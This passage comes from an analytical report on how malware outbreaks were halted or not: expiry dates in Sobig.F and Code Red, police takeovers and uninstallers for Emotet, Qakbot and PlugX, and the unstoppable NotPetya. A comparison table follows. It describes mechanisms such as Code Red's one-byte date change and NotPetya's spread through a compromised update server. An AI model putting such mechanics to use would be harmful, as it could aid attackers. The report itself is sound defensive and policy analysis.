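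This arrangement probably suited the author, because the expiry dates cleared the way for new versions, as version 0.5's date seems to have done for Stuxnet. Every Sobig version had an expiry date, and until Sobig.F a successor always followed, sometimes just before the old one expired and sometimes a week or two after. Earlier versions had installed software that turned victims' computers into hidden relays, and Datamation says each version left the author with more machines from which to launch the next. Security experts expected a Sobig.G within days of 10 September, but none had appeared by January 2004. The date stopped Sobig.F from spreading, but the series would end only if the author released no more versions.

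### Code Red: a date that only paused the outbreak

Code Red, the 2001 worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software, had a monthly timetable instead of a single expiry date. It spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month. On the 20th it stopped spreading and began flooding the White House website with traffic, and from about the 28th it did nothing. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown measured the worm's activity by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so a computer that repeatedly tried to reach web servers there was probably infected.

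The worm infected about 359,000 machines on 19 July. At midnight Universal Time, when its timetable moved on to the 20th, most of the infected machines stopped looking for victims. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, conclude that it would otherwise have infected more, although its growth was already slowing because few vulnerable machines were left. The flood that followed was easy to defeat because the worm targeted the website's numerical address instead of its name, and first checked that a web server was answering there. Taking the server off that address was enough to stop the attack, so the check worked as a second, presumably unintended, kill switch.

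The pause lasted less than two weeks. On 26 July, CERT/CC (2001), a US centre that coordinates responses to security incidents, warned that the worm would start spreading again on 1 August because some infected machines had the wrong date. Such a machine might still be searching for victims at the end of July. Any machines it infected that had correct clocks would wait until 1 August and then start searching too. A single machine with a wrong clock could therefore restart the outbreak, which was not true of Sobig.F.

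The warning proved correct. By the end of 1 August, Moore and colleagues had seen about 275,000 internet addresses spreading the worm. The total was lower than in July, probably because some owners had installed Microsoft's fix.

Most owners had not patched their machines, even though the date had given them time. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day to see whether they were still vulnerable. In the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return, the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5 per cent a day. After the worm came back, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 per cent.

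Steve Gibson of the software company GRC noted at the time that Code Red had no point of contact through which anyone could control it, so nobody could have ordered it to stop. He expected the worm to last a long time, since one server with the wrong date would keep it going. He also found that changing one byte of the program would disable the monthly shutdown.

Someone later made a similar change to Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw. Code Red II was programmed to stop on 1 October 2001 according to Moore and colleagues, or at the end of 2002 according to F-Secure's *Worm:W32/CodeRed.F*. A version that appeared in March 2003 differed from it by only two bytes. *Code Red II Variant on the Prowl* (Fisher, 2003) reports that these moved the stop date several thousand years into the future. A week later, Johannes Ullrich reported that about twice as many machines as usual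 were scanning for web servers, and he thought the new version was the likely reason. McBurnett (2003) forwarded his message to a mailing list for network operators. But Fisher reported that the new version had infected only a few machines at first, because most administrators had patched their servers since the original outbreak.

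## Uninstall commands sent through control servers

Unlike Code Red, a botnet receives commands and updates from its control servers. Whoever gains control of those servers can send an update that removes the malware, if the malware accepts it. Police have cleared Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX from many machines this way. Defenders could not do the same with the Conficker worm because it accepted only updates signed by its creators.

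### Emotet: replacing the next update

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. It arrived by email, and once on a machine it could download other malware, so its operators began selling access to infected machines to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In 2017 it disabled the network of a school district in North Carolina for about two weeks, costing the district more than $1.4 million. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), an FBI agent describes that case and the later police operation.

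Each machine infected with Emotet held a list of dozens of numerical addresses and tried them in turn roughly every fifteen minutes, so there was no control domain for defenders to take over. Most of the addresses belonged to ordinary web servers that the criminals had broken into, apparently without the owners' knowledge. These servers passed messages through a second layer of machines to a third, from which the operators sent their instructions. Taking a few web servers offline would have achieved little, because infected machines would have tried the next address on the list. Police needed control of the second and third layers, which the operators rented.

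*Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022), a talk by a prosecutor at the Frankfurt office that ran the German case, describes how investigators gained control of the botnet. The first lead was a server in Brazil whose logs anyone could read. The logs led to a server in Germany, which was a dead end, but Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (the BKA) found better leads by analysing the malware itself. Police took over the botnet on 26 January 2021 in an operation involving Germany and seven other countries.

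Police replaced an Emotet file with one of their own on servers they now controlled, and infected machines downloaded it as a routine update. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with a list of police servers, so the criminals could no longer communicate with the infected machines. The police servers relayed no data, but they recorded each machine's IP address so that somebody could warn its owner.

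### Removal three months later

The police file also contained what was in effect a kill date for Emotet. According to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the file was set to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021 by the computer's own clock. The first public report mistakenly gave the date as 25 March because the code numbers the months from zero, as Hasherezade and Segura (2021) explain in an analysis for the security company Malwarebytes.

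When SearchSecurity asked about the delay, the BKA pointed to its January statement, which said investigators wanted to identify the infected systems to secure evidence and let the owners clean their machines completely. Hasherezade and Segura similarly suggest that the delay gave administrators time to look for other infections. Emotet's presence was a good sign that a machine might have other malware, and removing Emotet at once would have removed that sign. In the meantime, police passed the addresses to national computer emergency teams, which worked through internet providers to reach the owners.

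The delay probably did little harm. *International Law Enforcement Takedown of NetWalker and Emotet* (Marañon, 2021) reported the uninstall date two days after the takeover, but this did not matter because machines with the police file could no longer receive anything from the criminals.

On 25 April, the file deleted the settings that made Emotet start with Windows and then shut the program down. It also tried to move Emotet's own file to another folder, but failed. Bertram also says that Emotet's processes ended and could not restart, while its file stayed on the machine "in quarantine". The BKA published a signature that helped owners find what remained of Emotet.

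The police file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, such as ransomware or programs that steal passwords. A computer owner who relied only on the police operation could still have lost files or money to one of Emotet's customers.

### How many machines received the file

Foreign police identified about 1.6 million internet addresses of computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021. Over 45,000 of them appeared to be in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. In April 2021, the BKA said that it had redirected more than 50,000 systems to its servers, about 3 per cent of the 1.6 million. The clean-up therefore went to far fewer devices than the 1.6 million stated in the headline of CPO Magazine's *Emotet Malware Taken Down By Global Law Enforcement Effort*.

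That percentage makes the operation look worse than it was, because the larger figure covers almost ten months. In that time, many owners would have cleaned their machines and many machines would have changed address.

The American figures are harder to explain. The FBI agent described the 45,000 computers as apparently still infected, but only about 2,000 in the United States had received the police file by 19 February, more than three weeks after the takeover. An infected machine that was switched on should have tried to contact the control servers hundreds of times a week. Some of the 45,000 had probably been clean for months, and others may have been off. The police also controlled only some of Emotet's servers at first, and a machine could receive their file only by contacting a server where they had replaced the original. The affidavit gives no estimate of how much each of these factors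 mattered.

### Emotet's return

Emotet came back in November 2021, less than ten months after the takeover. Machines infected with TrickBot, another piece of malware, began to download a new version of Emotet. In January, Marañon had named TrickBot as one of the programs that relied on Emotet to get onto machines.

The uninstall command could not have prevented Emotet's return. It worked only on copies that had received the police file, and new copies used new keys and connected to new servers that the police did not control. The file also did not protect cleaned machines against reinfection. Police had searched the premises of a suspect in Ukraine, but enough of Emotet's operators or their partners remained free to rebuild it.

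### Qakbot: removal without the wait

Qakbot was a similar business that spread by email and sold access to ransomware gangs. In August 2023, the FBI removed it in much the same way, but American agents wrote and sent the files themselves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports over 700,000 infected computers worldwide, including more than 200,000 in the United States.

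The FBI had gained access to computers used by Qakbot's administrators and obtained the botnet's encryption keys. Its warrant application, published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), describes the plan. Qakbot's front layer consisted of victims' computers with an extra module that relayed messages. The FBI would use Qakbot's own commands and keys to replace this module with an FBI version, which would have a different key to lock the administrators out. The FBI would then direct the relays to its own server. Ordinary infected machines contacted the relays every one to four minutes, and on their next contact the FBI server would send them a command to download an uninstaller.

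The application mentions no waiting period like the one for Emotet. The FBI's server would record addresses while handing out the uninstaller, so agents could warn owners afterwards. Like the Emotet file, the uninstaller left other malware in place. By December 2023, criminals were sending out a new version of Qakbot, though on a much smaller scale.

### PlugX: a command that anyone could send

PlugX is a family of programs for controlling other people's computers, and Chinese state-sponsored hackers have used it for years. Around 2020, a group called Mustang Panda released a version that copied itself to USB drives. It spread around the world, and its operators eventually abandoned the internet address of one of their control servers.

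In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia acquired the abandoned IP address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that machines at more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted it in the next six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day. The malware encrypted its messages but had no reliable way to check who was sending them, so anyone else who acquired the address could have taken control of the same machines.

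This version of PlugX already contained a self-delete command, which the server could trigger on any infected machine with the same single reply. But the command left the worm on USB drives, so a drive could reinfect a cleaned computer. Sekoia also developed a program that would clean any drive plugged in when it ran. This was more intrusive because it rearranged folders on the drive and deleted files that the malware had collected there.

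Sekoia could have sent the self-delete command to every machine that made contact. Instead, it offered what Aimé and Meslay call "sovereign disinfection", in which each country would decide whether to disinfect the machines on its own networks. According to a translated statement in Senki's *PlugX Infections*, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation after Sekoia reported several million victims worldwide, including several thousand in France. The removals began in July 2024, about ten months after Sekoia acquired the address. SC Magazine's *Joint France Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections* reports that about a hundred victims in six countries had their machines cleaned in the first days.

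Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* gives the final figures. Of 34 countries that asked for data about infections on their networks, 22 expressed interest in removal and ten carried it out. They mostly chose the self-delete command because it was less intrusive. The server sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, or nearly eleven per address. Some addresses probably served whole offices, and some machines may have been reinfected from a drive.

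The United States carried out its part of the operation under nine successive warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the malware was removed from about 4,258 computers and networks. Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) reports that at least 45,000 U.S. IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, though many may have belonged to the same machines as their addresses changed.

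PlugX was technically the easiest of the three botnets to clean up, but the removal reached only a small share of the infected machines. Police could remove Emotet only from machines that were switched on and in contact with the right server. Tens of thousands of PlugX machines made contact every day, but many were in countries that never authorised the uninstall command.

### Flame: authors who removed their own malware

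Malware authors rarely use an uninstall command on their own software, but the operators of Flame, a large spying program found mainly in the Middle East, used one in 2012. Researchers publicly reported Flame's existence on 28 May. Within days, some of its control servers sent infected computers a new module that deleted Flame's files and overwrote the space they had occupied with random data. Symantec caught the command on decoy machines it had set up to watch Flame.

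Flame already had a component called SUICIDE for removing itself, and it is unclear why its operators sent a new module instead. They presumably wanted to keep investigators from studying the program, since ordinary deletion often leaves files that a specialist can recover. The command reached only machines still in contact with servers the operators controlled.

This ended the spying on the victims, but it also left them no way to learn from their machines what the spies had taken. The German police delayed Emotet's removal partly to avoid losing this kind of evidence.

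### Conficker: control of the domains without the key

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day it used the date to generate a new list of domain names where it would look for updates. Its operators needed to register only one of these domains to send an update, so defenders would have to block them all. The first versions generated 250 names a day, and a version released in March 2009 raised this to 50,000.

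Defenders worked out the lists of domain names in advance. A coalition that included Microsoft and organisations that run the domain name system registered or blocked the names before the attackers could use them. Infected machines then contacted the defenders' sinkholes, as machines infected with Emotet and PlugX later did.

But the defenders could not tell those machines to remove the worm, because Conficker ran a downloaded file only if it carried a valid digital signature. Signing a file required a private key that only the worm's creators had. Conficker contained the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them, so defenders could not learn how to sign a file by studying the worm. They could do little more than count the infected machines and warn their owners.

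The malware's authors could still update infected machines. In April 2009, they sent out an update that the machines passed directly to one another, without using the domains. They later abandoned the botnet, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over the domains.

### Keys that keep out rescuers

Conficker's signature check protected its victims from other criminals, who could not take over the botnet by registering a domain, but it also kept out people who wanted to clean it up. Sekoia could help PlugX's victims because that malware, like WannaCry, had no check on who was controlling it, which also left it open to criminals. A control channel that authenticates commands blocks everyone without the key, including people trying to help.

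Police got past this check with Emotet and Qakbot, which both encrypted their traffic with keys that their operators held. They did it by taking over the operators' servers and, with Qakbot, obtaining the keys. This took long investigations and cooperation between several countries, which would deter most impostors. Conficker's defenders might also have succeeded if they had found the private key. But once an author has lost or destroyed such a key, nobody can send a valid order.

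Designers might try to separate the power to stop software from the power to do anything else with it. A self-delete command open to everyone would not harm malware's victims if strangers could send no other command. In PlugX, the same channel also let the sender install and run programs, so the access that helped Sekoia could also have helped an attacker.

The separation helps less with software that people rely on, because an impostor can do damage just by stopping it. A hospital would not want its record system to obey a stop command from anyone on the internet. Designers of such software need to check who is giving the order and ensure that a legitimate person will still have the key years later. Shutdown orders for AI systems raise the same problem.

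### Permission to change other people's computers

A removal command changes software on a computer, usually without the consent of the owner, who may not know about the infection. American law makes it a crime to damage a computer intentionally by sending it a program or command without authorisation. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system, which, read literally, could include deleting malware. Private researchers therefore have good reason to leave the command to the authorities, as Sekoia did.

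The FBI relied on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure in its operations against Emotet and Qakbot. A judge can normally authorise searches only in their own district. The rule makes an exception for remote searches of computers that hackers have damaged and that are located in five or more districts, so one warrant can cover thousands of computers whose owners nobody has yet identified.

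The rule fits a little awkwardly, because it covers searching computers and seizing or copying information but does not mention deleting anything. In the Qakbot application, the government asked to seize the malware's encryption keys and server lists, along with the addresses needed to see whether criminals still controlled a machine. It described replacing Qakbot's relay module as a way for the FBI to communicate with the infected computers and search them. By the time of PlugX, the Justice Department was plainly describing its warrants as authorising deletion.

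In the Emotet operation, foreign police had replaced the file on a server outside the United States. The FBI agent still sought a warrant, out of "an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that American and foreign police were acting together. It was the fourth warrant in the operation and covered fourteen days.

German prosecutors had a different problem, because Emotet's servers changed constantly and an order that named particular machines would soon have been out of date. Bertram describes a "hybrid" court order that combined seizure with the use of technical means and covered newly discovered systems. But Netzpolitik.org's *Emotet-Takedown*, an article from a German news site on digital rights, argued that the BKA had probably still exceeded its powers. It accepted that the operation was a great success but called for a legal review.

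In June 2026, the German government introduced a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), and both chambers of parliament approved the legislation in November, as *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) report. The bill as introduced lets federal police redirect malicious traffic and read, delete or change malware's data on a computer without telling the owner. They must limit changes to that data as far as technically possible and reverse them when the measure ends, unless reversal is impossible or would defeat the measure's purpose.

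The bill sets its strictest conditions for measures that would let police collect data from private computers without consent. Police may take such measures only against urgent dangers, such as a threat to many people's computers, and they need a court order. In an emergency, senior officials can give the order themselves, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days.

### Objections to remote clean-up

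The most obvious objection is that the machines' owners never agreed. Ilia Kolochenko of the security company ImmuniWeb told CPO Magazine that privacy advocates might come to see such operations as intrusive and unwarranted. The usual reply is that criminals already control the machines, and that police cannot ask permission from people they have not identified. Conficker supports this reply, since a great many machines stayed infected for years when owners were only warned. But the reply doesn't justify failing to tell owners after the malware has been removed.

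The FBI did plan to notify the computers' owners. For Qakbot, it asked to delay notice until thirty days after the operation, because an early warning would probably have reached Qakbot's administrators and given them time to destroy evidence or flee. For PlugX, it notified owners through their internet providers, though some may not have read or understood the message.

Kolochenko also warned that removal might damage a machine with an unusual configuration. The FBI says it tested the Qakbot files extensively and reviewed their source code, and that it tested the PlugX commands before using them. Testing lowers the risk, but nobody can test every combination of software on 700,000 computers. PlugX's self-delete command could do less harm than the program for cleaning USB drives, which may be why most countries preferred the command even though it left the drives infected.

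His last concern was that hostile states might copy the method and disguise hacking as a clean-up. Court orders cannot prevent this, and a state that wanted cover could presumably get an order from its own courts. Publishing the legal papers helps somewhat. The American affidavits state what the files would change and collect, so outside researchers can compare that with what arrives on an infected machine. Hasherezade and Segura did much of this for the Emotet file before its removal date.

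Sven Herpig of the German think tank interface also objected that an earlier draft of the German law gave several agencies overlapping powers without first fixing known faults in how they work together. The bill requires the Federal Police to consult the national cybersecurity agency when ordering traffic redirected, but not to obtain its agreement. Two agencies could therefore still interfere with each other, much as Cisco's products interfered with the SUNBURST kill switch. For example, one agency could block a server that the other was using to send a removal command.

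## NotPetya: malware that nobody could call back

Police could remove Emotet and Qakbot from infected machines because those machines regularly contacted servers for instructions. NotPetya, a worm released in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, spread in copies that ran without outside instructions. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their data by paying because the worm had destroyed it.

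The American and British governments blamed Russia the following February (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*). Russia denied responsibility. According to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp (2023), several governments named Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Security companies call this group Sandworm and link it to power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

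### 27 June 2017, step by step

The worm came in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) reports that about a million businesses, or 80 per cent of businesses in Ukraine, used M.E.Doc to pay their taxes. Foreign companies with an office in the country often had it too.

The attackers had access to M.E.Doc's updates by April 2017. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) identifies a backdoor in three updates, from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, which customers installed as ordinary updates.

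On 27 June, an intruder used a stolen administrator's password to log in to the update server and redirect its traffic to a machine the attackers controlled. The redirection lasted from 9:12 a.m. to 12:31 p.m. Universal Time, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*, which reconstructs the timing from the server's logs. The backdoor checked for commands every two minutes, and during those hours it apparently received one to install and run NotPetya.

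From there the worm spread through each company's network by itself. It could use the Windows flaw that WannaCry had exploited, but it also collected passwords from the infected computer and used them to log in to others. One infected machine with an administrator's password could therefore expose a whole company, including computers that had Microsoft's fix for the flaw. A Maersk executive told Computer Weekly that the Danish shipping company had installed the fix, which blocked only one of the worm's routes. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) reports that the worm brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds.

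After infecting a computer, the worm scheduled a restart for 10 to 60 minutes later, according to Kaspersky's *Schroedinger's Pet(ya)* (2017). In the meantime, it encrypted files and searched for more machines to infect. After the restart, it encrypted the index that Windows uses to find files on the disk. Some screens showed a fake message about repairing the disk, with a warning not to switch the computer off. The worm then displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin.

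The delay gave owners a small chance to limit the damage. Positive Technologies' *Everything you wanted to know about NotPetya but were afraid to ask* (2017) puts the delay at one to two hours and explains that a standard Windows repair command could make the computer start normally again, though it would not recover encrypted files. But the owner had to know about the infection before the restart, and at Maersk's headquarters the first sign was computers restarting by themselves.

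### Why payment could not help

Ransomware of this type normally shows each victim an ID that contains, in encrypted form, the information the criminals need to work out the decryption key. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* reports that NotPetya's ID was random data, so the attackers could not have used it to recover anyone's disk. A reader objected that they might have kept a list matching each ID to a key, but the worm would have had to send them each ID and key, and the published analyses don't describe it doing so. Matt Suiche, who had registered the second WannaCry domain, separately concluded in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* that the ransom demand was a lure for the media.

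The attackers could in principle have decrypted the files that the worm encrypted before the restart. The worm left the key to those files on the disk, encrypted so that only the attackers' private key could decrypt it. The victim would still have needed a readable disk and a way to contact the attackers.

Victims could contact the attackers only through a mailbox at the email provider Posteo, and Kaspersky saw reports the same day that it was already closed. By then the attackers had received 24 payments worth just under $6,000. Some of Kaspersky's readers complained that the closure punished victims who were willing to pay. The closure probably did those victims little harm, since their disks were beyond recovery, but researchers established this only a day later. With real ransomware, closing the mailbox could have cut victims off from the only people who had the key.

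### Orders for the backdoor, none for the worm

The attackers could send commands, but only to computers running the altered version of M.E.Doc, which contained a backdoor that could run commands, copy files and install programs. The backdoor exchanged messages with M.E.Doc's own update server and hid them in routine update checks, so defenders had no suspicious domain to sinkhole. Its commands used a fixed encryption key stored in its code, so anyone who controlled the update server could probably have sent it commands.

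WannaCry checked a domain before it spread, but none of these analyses describes NotPetya checking a domain, an expiry date or a control server. Its checks were all local. The security company LogRhythm found that it checked what rights it had on the computer, which antivirus products were running, and whether a certain file was present. Like the AI worm that Guan and colleagues later built, it needed no central server that somebody could take offline.

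If the attackers had changed their minds an hour after the release, they could have stopped redirecting the update server, which would have kept the worm from M.E.Doc customers who had not yet received it. They did restore the server's settings at about 12:33 p.m., and Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organisations after the redirection ended. They probably did this to hide their tracks, since someone also wiped the machine they had used later that evening. Restoring the settings did not stop copies already running inside companies. An order through the backdoor would have reached the first infected computer in each company, if that computer still worked, but not the others.

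M.E.Doc's maker could remove the backdoor with an ordinary update, and ESET thinks it once did so by accident. On 18 May the attackers used the backdoor to send out different ransomware, but it infected few machines, probably because most customers had already installed a clean update released the day before.

Companies could also keep the worm out by cutting off their connection to the update server, which Sailer (2017) of Deutsche Telekom advised them to do temporarily. This could not help a company where the worm was already spreading. Oleh Derevianko, founder of the Ukrainian security company ISSP, spent the day telling executives who called him to disconnect their networks, even if that meant shutting down the whole business, but many called too late.

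### The "perfc" vaccine

Researchers did find one way to make NotPetya stop. When it started with administrator rights, it checked the Windows folder for a file with its own name but no extension. The original program was called perfc.dat, so it looked for a file called "perfc" and exited if the file was there. The check was presumably meant to keep the worm from attacking the same computer twice, but anyone could use it to protect a computer by creating an empty file with that name.

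The file that Positive Technologies called a kill switch was really a vaccine, because someone had to put it on each machine before the worm arrived, or at the latest in the first moments of an infection. A company could perhaps have installed it quickly with its usual management software, but only if it knew about the file while its network was still working.

The vaccine also had technical gaps. Without administrator rights, the worm could not check for the vaccine file, so it encrypted files anyway, though the computer could still start. The protection also depended on the worm's filename. When LogRhythm ran a copy under another name, the copy ignored "perfc" and looked for a file matching the new name. Sailer considered the long-term protection weak for this reason.

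### The damage, and a server that was offline by chance

Ukraine's cyber police confirmed that NotPetya had affected more than 2,000 companies in the country. A senior Ukrainian official estimated that the worm had wiped a tenth of all computers in Ukraine. The victims included hospitals, banks, airports and nearly every federal agency. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer told the journalist Julia Angwin that NotPetya affected 65 countries.

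At Maersk, the infection began on a single computer in Odessa, where a finance executive had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed. The malware stopped work at 17 of the company's 76 port terminals, from Los Angeles to Mumbai. Staff ran through the headquarters telling colleagues to unplug their machines, and the IT department needed more than two hours to disconnect the global network. In 2016, some of Maersk's IT executives warned that the network had too few internal barriers. The company approved and budgeted a redesign but never carried it out.

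Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the servers that determine which users can access which systems. It had about 150 of these, and each copied its data to the others so that any one could replace the rest. The worm wiped all but one at nearly the same time. The survivor was in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked it offline before the attack. The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, and nobody there had a British visa, so an employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew to London with it.

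Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, although full recovery took nearly two months. The company estimated the cost at $250 million to $300 million. The drug company Merck reported losses of $870 million. Its production stopped, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that Merck had to borrow HPV vaccine from the US government's emergency stockpile.

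The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, which Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser at the time, confirmed to WIRED. The estimate is hard to check. The six company losses that WIRED reports add up to only about $2.3 billion, so most of the total must come from victims that published no figures and from knock-on costs, such as those of truckers stuck outside Maersk's ports.

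### Did the attackers intend the wider spread?

The attackers almost certainly wanted to destroy data in Ukraine, but researchers disagree about whether they also wanted to hit companies elsewhere. Craig Williams of Cisco Talos told WIRED that Russia knew how much harm the worm would do abroad and meant to punish anyone doing business in Ukraine. Steinberg and colleagues interpret the attack the same way.

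Some technical evidence supports this view. The backdoor collected the official registration numbers of the organisations using each copy of M.E.Doc, so the attackers could tell exactly which companies they had access to, including multinationals. They could apparently have spared those companies, and there is no sign that they tried. But a registration number doesn't show how a branch office's network connects to headquarters. The attackers may have known that Maersk's Ukrainian business was exposed without knowing that the worm could spread from there to Los Angeles.

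Maschmeyer argues instead in *The Subversive Trilemma* that NotPetya's scale resulted from a loss of control. He says hackers have to trade off speed, strength of effects and control. Sandworm took about six months to adapt existing malware into NotPetya, but spent 31 months preparing its 2016 attack on Kyiv's power grid. The worm also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which is hard to explain if the attackers had full control. The Irregular Warfare Initiative notes that nobody has tried to measure the harm to Russia, so it is unclear how much weight this evidence deserves.

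ISSP's staff have another theory, that the attackers wanted to wipe evidence of months of spying. That would explain the destruction, but it leaves open whether the attackers intended the malware to spread beyond Ukraine.

The spread inside companies was certainly deliberate. Gofman (2017), a researcher at Microsoft, called the worm's methods of spreading "sophisticated and well tested". Stuxnet checked for particular equipment before doing any damage, but the published analyses of NotPetya describe nothing that would have confined it to Ukraine. The attackers knew that foreign companies used M.E.Doc, and they released a worm with no limit on where it could spread and no way to recall it. This shows that they were willing to risk serious harm abroad, but not that they wanted it. If Maschmeyer is right, they might have welcomed a way to stop it.

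### The Morris worm: a warning that came too late

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, did try to stop the Morris worm, which he had released in November 1988 to demonstrate security flaws. The worm overloaded computers by infecting the same machines repeatedly.

This happened partly because Morris had tried to defeat a vaccine. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would set up their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes". He underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an MIT study of the worm, also found timing errors in the check that let extra copies keep running.

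Restarting a computer removed the worm, but other infected computers could infect it again. One group at MIT spent hours trying to clear its machines, which kept reinfecting one another.

When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, about ten and a half hours after the worm's apparent release, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list about the internet. The warning gave three steps for preventing further infections and included an apology on behalf of the worm's author, which Seeley's *Tour of the Worm* quotes.

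Eichin and Rochlis judge that Sudduth's message did "almost no good". They describe a 20-hour delay at one relay machine and another six hours before it reached their system at MIT. But the mail headers they reproduce show that it arrived there at 5:59 a.m. on 5 November, just over two days after he sent it.

The court blamed a clogged network, and the FBI similarly says that few people got the message in time because the worm had damaged the network so badly. Eichin and Rochlis add that administrators made the problem worse. Many sites shut off their mail because the worm was arriving partly through the email system. The worm still had other ways in, but these sites could no longer receive emailed instructions for stopping it. The relay that held up Sudduth's message was offline for most of the crisis. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes the same problem with the first fixes from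 Berkeley, which were ready by 5 a.m. on 3 November but spread slowly because sites had disconnected to quarantine themselves.

The administrators had good reason to disconnect completely, because it was very effective at keeping the worm out. MIT's Media Lab announced at 3:10 a.m. that it would exchange no outside mail until somebody found a way to kill the worm and told everyone about it "without using email". Sudduth emailed his instructions 24 minutes later.

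Prompt delivery of the warning would have helped, because it described a flaw in a program called finger that researchers at Berkeley did not discover until about 8 a.m. and the team at MIT did not recognise until that evening. But the warning had no effect on the worm. It was advice to administrators, who would have had to trust an anonymous message and change their systems by hand. The three steps also left open one of the worm's routes, through machines that accepted each other's users without a password.

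Because mail was broken, defenders communicated partly by telephone. Researchers at MIT called Berkeley and NASA to find out what others had learned. Calling was harder for Maersk's staff in 2017, because their desk phones stopped working when the company shut down its network.

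## Which switches worked, who could use them and how far they reached

The table below compares twelve pieces of malware. "Release to halt" is the time from the malware's release to the first stop signal that worked. A dash means "not applicable".

| Malware | Stop signal | Intended user | Actual user | Release to halt | Reach | Effect on running copies | Damage undone | Later versions that escaped the switch |
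|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | A web domain answers | Unclear, perhaps nobody | Outside researcher | About 7 hours | New copies that could open the website directly | Could keep spreading for up to a day | None | Yes, nearly all unable to encrypt |
| SUNBURST | A listed address in a DNS reply | Probably the authors, to avoid detection | Two security teams and a registrar | About 9 months | Copies still contacting the domain | Shut down | None | None reported |
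| Stuxnet 1.x | 24 June 2012 on the clock | Authors | Nobody (automatic) | 3 years | New computers with a correct clock | Kept running | None | None reported |
| Sobig.F | 10 September 2003 on the clock | Author | Nobody (automatic) | 23 days | Nearly all copies | Stopped sending email, still looked for updates | None | None by January 2004 |
| Code Red | The 20th of the month on the clock | Author | Nobody (automatic) | About 14 hours | Most copies, until the 1st | Attacked one website, then went idle | None | None reported, but someone moved Code Red II's date |
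| Emotet | Update from control servers | Operators | Police | About 7 years | Over 50,000 machines | Lost contact with the criminals, ended 3 months later | None | Yes, within 10 months |
| Qakbot | Uninstaller from control servers | Operators | FBI | Many years | Unknown share of 700,000 machines | Ended | None | Yes, within 4 months |
| PlugX (USB version) | Self-delete command | Operators | Police, through Sekoia's server | About 4 years | At least 5,539 addresses | Deleted themselves, but not from USB drives | None | None reported |
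| Flame | Removal module | Operators | Operators | Unknown | Machines in contact with the operators' remaining servers | Deleted themselves | None, and evidence lost | None reported |
| Conficker | Signed update | Operators | Nobody | Never | None | Kept running | None | – |
| NotPetya | None | – | Nobody | Never | None | Kept running | None | – |
| Morris worm | None | – | Nobody | Never | None | Ran until someone restarted or cleaned the machine | None | – |

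### Who sent the signal

Outsiders stopped five of the twelve: WannaCry, SUNBURST, Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX. Only Flame's operators sent a working stop order to their own malware. Stuxnet, Sobig.F and Code Red stopped on preset dates without a signal, and nobody used one to stop the other three.

The outsiders mostly used features that the malware's developers had built for other purposes. SUNBURST's address list probably helped to hide it, and the operators of Emotet and Qakbot ran their botnets through the update channels. WannaCry's domain check was more likely a sandbox test than a deliberate switch. Only PlugX had a command designed to remove it. In all five cases, the outsiders first gained control of a domain or server that the malware contacted. This was not enough against Conficker, because the defenders lacked the signing key.

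Only WannaCry and Code Red halted within a day of release, and in both cases the stop condition was already in every copy. SUNBURST also had a built-in stop condition, but it took about nine months for anyone to discover the malware and use that condition.

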